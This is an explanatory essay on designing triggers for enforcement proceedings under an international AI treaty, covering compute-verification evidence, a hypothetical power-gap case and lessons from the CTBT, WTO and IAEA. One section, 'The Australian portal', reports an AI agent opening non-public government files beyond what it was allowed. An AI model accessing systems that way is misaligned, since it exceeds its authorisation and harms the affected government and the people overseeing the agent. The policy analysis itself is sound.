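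Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Developers whose computing power exceeded a certain level would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. The institutes could intervene without waiting for one state to accuse another.

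However, a pause order concerns a developer's project, so if a government let a company ignore it, somebody would still have to accuse that government of breaching the treaty. Much would also depend on whether foreign institutes could pause a project against the wishes of the developer's own government.

The evidence for a pause could be harder to judge than a count of computing operations. Scholefield and colleagues explain that small changes in how testers phrase their questions can significantly alter a model's results, and the UK's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe. If developers had to prove safety, the institutes could order a pause simply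 because a developer had not done so.

A formal procedure may be a long way off even if governments follow MIRI's plan. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits only after that. During the early stages, a government that suspected cheating would have to raise it privately, as the United States did over Sverdlovsk in 1980, or accuse the other publicly.

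## Who should be able to start proceedings under an AI treaty?

MIRI's two drafts let any party raise a concern about another, but a council must then approve an inspection. Drafters have other choices. They could give the trigger to:

- states only, as in the BWC;
- the secretariat only, so that governments could send it tips but not open a case themselves;
- either a state or the secretariat;
- the secretariat, with a board of states that can stop a case but need not approve it;
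- nobody in particular, by providing that a case goes forward whenever a state exceeds a measurable limit or refuses access.

The choice depends partly on who would notice a violation, since nobody can open a case about something they don't know about.

### What evidence would a violation leave?

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so a large violation is hard to hide completely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, divides the verifier's job in two: confirming that a country's declarations about its computing were accurate and the computing followed the rules, and confirming that the country did no large-scale computing it didn't declare. A country that wants to cheat can choose the check that is easier to evade, so the system is only about as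 good as the weaker of the two.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who can gather it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Chips that have left a declared site or never appeared on a list | The secretariat, by counting chips and installing cameras | Smuggled chips may never reach the register |
| Power use | More computing than the operator declared | The secretariat, with its own meters | Many innocent causes |
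| Workload records | Which models a data centre trained or ran | The operator, which must let the secretariat check them | They contain commercial and military secrets |
| Staff | Secret projects, false records, orders from officials | The secretariat, through interviews and confidential reporting | Employees may be loyal or afraid |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites and private conversations | States | Others can rarely check it |

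Chips are probably the best place for inspectors to start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips through the supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because several smaller sites can train one model together. Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them in. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Under that rule, an inspector who found an undeclared data centre would only have to count its chips, not work out what they had been used for.

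Power readings are harder to interpret. Scher and Thiergart doubt that an inspector could reliably tell training from other work by its power use if a government tried to disguise the training. Baker and colleagues would use meters mainly to estimate a site's total computing, and then check whether the declared jobs added up to that amount. Researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a given job should use.

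To check the workload records themselves, inspectors could re-run part of a declared job in a secure facility that both sides trust and compare the results. The facility might release only a yes or a no to protect the operator's trade secrets, but that would make a case harder to argue. IAEA inspectors can describe uranium particles to their Board, whereas an AI inspectorate might have to ask governments to act on a machine's "no" without further detail. Baker and colleagues note that human auditors could receive more detail, with some loss of confidentiality.

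Whistleblower schemes need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so many people would have to keep quiet about a secret project of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees could visit the verifier for equally long meetings, which would make it harder for an employer to tell who had talked. A project that relied on AI systems for its engineering might need fewer people. Developers could train those systems to report violations, but the people running the project could remove that training.

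Only states have spies, intercepted messages and the best satellites. Baker and colleagues think a government under inspection may trust a third party more easily than a rival, but that third parties "would lack major states' intelligence capabilities". A secretariat could buy commercial satellite images, as the IAEA does, though a violator can put a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building. The secretariat could therefore gather much of the evidence about declared sites itself, but it would depend heavily on governments and whistleblowers for evidence about hidden ones.

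### The Australian portal

A government may not know that an AI system has affected it. SBS News (September 2026) and The Straits Times (October 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, opened non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. This was not a treaty breach, because no AI treaty covered the agent's conduct and the agent belonged to a company rather than a foreign government.

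If a treaty had banned such intrusions and only states could start a case, Australia could not have complained until twelve weeks later. A secretariat could not have acted sooner unless somebody had told it about the intrusion. OpenAI was better placed than either to find out, because it had access to its own agent's activity. Letting someone other than states start proceedings would not have shortened the delay, but requiring developers to report incidents might have.

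An AI treaty will have to deal with private companies more often than weapons treaties do. Pearce points out in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that private companies are likely to do most AI development, so the rules would have to cover them as well as governments. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would count against them. Those reports should go to the secretariat as well as the national government, because the government may prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

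### A hypothetical case

The following case is hypothetical, and its figures are only illustrative.

Suppose State A has declared a data centre with 20,000 AI chips and says it only runs existing models. In one month the secretariat's meters record 16,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, but the workload records account for only 14,400. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the missing 1,600 megawatt-hours are enough for about 1.1 million chip-hours. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in their draft, takes about 270,000 chip-hours. The unexplained 10 per cent of the electricity could therefore have powered four such runs, but the gap could also be the result of a faulty meter or inefficient cooling.

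Meanwhile, State B's satellites have photographed a new building 300 kilometres away that is not on State A's register. It has its own electricity substation and rows of large cooling units, so State B's analysts suspect it is a second data centre, but they cannot see inside.

The secretariat knows about the power gap and State B knows about the building, but neither knows what the other has found. The remaining parties know about neither clue, and only State A can tell whether the two are connected.

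Assume that once a case is open, State A must explain itself and admit inspectors to any site named in the case.

| Who holds the trigger | Who can act, and on what | Who can keep a case from starting or stop it early |
|---|---|---|
| States only | State B, on the building | State B, by staying silent |
| Secretariat only | The secretariat, on the power gap | The director-general, by doing nothing |
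| Either | Both, each on its own clue | Neither can alone |
| Secretariat, with a board that can stop it | The secretariat, on the power gap | The director-general, or a large majority of the board |
| Automatic | Nobody has to; the gap or a refusal is enough | Anyone who can falsify the measurements or argue about them |

### States only

Governments are more likely to accept a treaty under which only governments can bring accusations. They also have the best intelligence about hidden sites, and the secretariat can stay out of political quarrels if it doesn't have to accuse anyone.

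The CTBT, the 1996 ban on nuclear explosions, is the most carefully designed example. The treaty text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), allows any party to request an inspection of a suspected explosion. The secretariat runs a worldwide network of sensors and must give every party its raw data and analyses, so a country without satellites can base a request on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, which explains the American reading of the treaty, adds that the secretariat may not judge whether a state has complied. A party can also ask the suspected state to explain an ambiguous event, and the Arms Control Association says the state must answer within 48 hours.

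An AI treaty could not copy this arrangement completely, because workload records may contain a company's most valuable work or a military project, while seismic readings reveal few national secrets. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, warns that monitoring a state's AI systems could expose sensitive information and make agreements harder to reach. It proposes AI agents that would refuse instructions to violate a treaty. This would help with violations that agents commit, but it would not stop a government from using agents that follow no treaty.

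If only states can start proceedings, the main risk is that none will. State B may stay silent because it doesn't want to reveal how good its satellites are, or because it is negotiating a trade deal with State A. The secretariat could then take no formal action on the gap in the power records. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring the secretariat to tell all parties which site had an unexplained gap, without giving them the records. State B would then have a reason to look at its satellite photographs again, and another state might ask about the gap if State B did not.

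State A would probably also challenge the evidence. During the CTBT negotiations, some governments wanted to exclude national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors) because only a few countries had good ones. The United States insisted on including them, and the final text allows such information if the state obtained it in line with international law. That condition would matter more for AI, where much of the intelligence might come from hacking into laboratories. Drafters should settle whether a state can use stolen files to open a case.

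### The secretariat only

A secretariat can ask State A about its electricity use without anyone having to accuse that state of cheating. It can also apply the same standard to every country and start with mild measures. Baker and colleagues list increasingly serious responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and partial penalties. The first step would probably resolve many power gaps, for example when a state finds and repairs a faulty meter.

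But starting proceedings would depend on one office, which may know too little or be afraid to act. In the hypothetical case, State A might blame its cooling system, and inspectors who had never heard of the second building might accept that explanation. State B could send its photographs but could not make the director-general use them. The United States had José Bustani removed as director-general of the OPCW in 2002, and later heads of any agency know that a powerful member can do this.

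State B would still have the right to go to the Security Council under the UN Charter, so a treaty cannot give a secretariat sole control over accusations. The treaty can only determine which accusations lead to an inspection. If State B had no way to get an inspection, it might publish its photographs, and the argument would take place in the press before any inspector had seen the building.

### Either a state or the secretariat

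If both State B and the secretariat can open a case, neither can suppress one alone. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that State B would act and a 50 per cent chance that the secretariat would. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5), or 65 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because each may wait for the other. State B would prefer to let the secretariat take the blame, and a director-general who was afraid to act could say that no government had complained.

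The treaty should require the secretariat to combine cases about the same country. The power gap and the photographs would then be in one file, where each makes the other more suspicious. This is a large advantage over letting only states or only the agency start proceedings.

Letting individual states start proceedings would lead to more bad complaints. A government could accuse a rival without much evidence, as Russia did in 2022, or use inspections to learn about a competitor's technology. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which is not yet in force, forbids unfounded or abusive inspection requests. If a state makes one, the treaty's Executive Council can suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. An AI treaty could copy these penalties, but it should apply them only to complaints made in bad faith. A state that risked a penalty every time a suspicious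 building turned out to be a refrigerated warehouse would rarely request an inspection.

### A board that can stop a case but need not approve it

During the CTBT negotiations, governments argued for a long time about whether the Executive Council should have to approve inspections. Some wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council stopped it in time. Others wanted a "green light" from the Council first, and some of them wanted approval to require a two-thirds majority.

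The negotiators compromised by requiring 30 of the Council's 51 members to vote for an inspection before it can go ahead. This is more than a simple majority (26) but less than two thirds (34), and 22 abstentions are enough to prevent an inspection. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself, the Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

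Once an inspection is under way, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and they continue unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop them. An inspection under the CTBT is therefore fairly hard to start, but also hard to stop once it is producing evidence. Nobody has tried this, because the treaty is not in force. According to ADST (2016), an American organization that collects diplomats' recollections, eight countries whose ratification the treaty needs had not yet ratified it, including the United States and China.

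The WTO uses a much stronger red light. A panel's report on a dispute takes effect unless a party appeals or every WTO member present agrees to reject it. Such a rejection practically never happens, because the winning party would have to agree to it. Before 1995, members had to adopt a report by consensus, so the losing government could block it.

Whether members must vote to start a case (a green light) or to stop one (a red light) can matter more than the size of the majority required. The table scales these rules to the IAEA's 35-member Board and applies them to three of its past votes. Those votes were on findings and a referral, not on whether to open a case, and governments might have voted differently under other rules.

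| Vote (for–against–abstaining) | IAEA rule: more for than against | CTBT proportion: 21 in favour | CWC proportion: goes ahead unless 27 object | WTO rule: goes ahead unless all object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, June 2011 (17–6–11) | Passes | Fails | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Iran, June 2025 (19–3–11) | Passes | Fails | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Iran, September 2026 (23–3–8) | Passes | Passes | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

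Three to six members voted against each of these resolutions. Most of the other governments that did not support them abstained, and under a red-light rule their abstentions would no longer have helped the accused. In the hypothetical case, the secretariat would open an investigation into the power gap, and State A would need 27 of the 35 board members to vote to stop it. Governments that wanted good relations with both sides could do nothing.

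A board that can hardly ever stop a case would usually have to let unfounded ones proceed. If the secretariat misread its meters, inspectors might enter a sensitive site for no good reason. The CWC's three-quarters rule is a better model than the WTO's rule because a large majority can still correct an obvious mistake. The design would also leave State B's photographs out of the case unless State B handed them over. And a director-general who feared losing a vote or offending a major donor might still not open the case.

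### Automatic referral

Unlike the other designs, an automatic rule also sends the case to the Security Council. It doesn't require anyone to accuse State A, and nobody can delay it by persuading a board to wait. The IAEA Board made its report 454 days after its latest finding on Iran, and an automatic rule could have shortened that to a few days. Small and large countries would also know in advance exactly what would happen to them.

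A numerical limit can produce false alarms because measurements are never perfect. If inspectors checked 200 data centres every month and 1 per cent of the checks wrongly showed a serious gap, there would be 200 × 12 × 0.01 = 24 false alarms a year, and the Security Council would soon start ignoring them. If inspectors first had to check each alarm with a separate test that wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 20, only about one false case a year would reach the Council. But more would reach it if both tests shared the same error, and a second test takes time.

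A higher limit would also produce fewer false alarms, but it would let larger violations go undetected. In the hypothetical case, a limit of 15 per cent would miss State A's gap, which was large enough for four banned training runs. Fixed limits on computing also become less useful over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. Somebody would have to keep revising the limits, and governments would argue about the revisions instead of individual cases.

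Refusal of access works better as an automatic trigger because inspectors can easily tell whether they were let in. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what was inside. State B's photographs would also become more useful, because they would only have to justify a request to visit. If State A still refused after, say, five days, the refusal would go to the Council.

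The treaty would need to define refusal carefully. The CTBT lets a state restrict access to protect secrets, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. An AI company might likewise let inspectors count its chips but not read its code. The treaty should also make an exception for real danger, though Iran's dispute with the IAEA over its bombed sites shows how long governments can argue about that. The secretariat would have to screen tips so that a hostile state could not provoke refusals with false ones.

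### Combining the designs

A treaty can use different triggers for different kinds of evidence, since none of the five triggers is good enough alone. An unexplained power gap should automatically lead to a question, not to a referral, because the technology for interpreting such gaps is still immature. If the answer is unsatisfactory, either the secretariat or a state should be able to open a formal case. The secretariat would check that a state's complaint contained some evidence, and the case would then go ahead unless three quarters of the board voted to stop it. A clear refusal of access would go to the Security Council automatically.

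In the hypothetical case, the secretariat would ask State A about its electricity as soon as the meters showed the gap, and would tell all parties that it had asked. State B could then send its photographs in confidence, which is easier than making a public accusation, and the secretariat would ask to see the building. State A would then have to allow the visit, refuse publicly or win over most of the board.

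This plan would still fail if State A falsified its meters and nobody noticed the building. It also gives the secretariat a lot of influence, so the board needs some power to stop it. The proposal rests mostly on experience with nuclear, chemical and trade disputes, and nobody has tested it on AI.

### Does the trigger matter if the accused has a veto?

If State A were the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, it could veto any sanctions or binding demand, no matter who started the case. This is a serious objection to spending much effort on deciding who can start proceedings, and it is probably correct for Council action against those two countries.

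The Council could still matter for other countries that host large data centres. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI because they both feared it, they would share an interest in stopping a third country from exceeding those limits. The permanent members cooperated in a similar way on Iran in 2006, but that cooperation had ended by 2026, and either the United States or China might protect a partner.

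When the accused state is one of the two powers, the rule on who can start proceedings mainly affects what goes on the public record and how other governments respond. Baker and colleagues list responses that do not need the Council, including sanctions, export controls and ending one's own compliance. The CTBT would let its conference of parties suspend some of a violator's rights and recommend collective measures. Such measures are more promising than usual for an AI treaty because a handful of countries supply the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Some of these countries, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, have no Council veto but do have considerable economic influence.

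Other governments would be more likely to act after an independent investigation than after an accusation by the United States or China against the other. Even then, many depend too heavily on one or both powers to punish them. A public finding can also do harm. If a treaty allowed military strikes on data centres, as MIRI's drafts do, a government could cite the finding to justify an attack. The secretariat would therefore have to state clearly whether it had found a banned training run, found unexplained electricity use, or only been refused access to a site.

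A strong trigger could also keep the United States and China out of the treaty. Neither had ratified the CTBT twenty years after its adoption, even though an inspection under it needs 30 votes, and Scher and colleagues thought it necessary to give both a veto over inspections. If the two countries insisted on that veto, drafters could still ask for a weaker provision that lets the secretariat tell every party, without anyone's permission, that it had found a discrepancy at a named site or that a government had refused to let it in.
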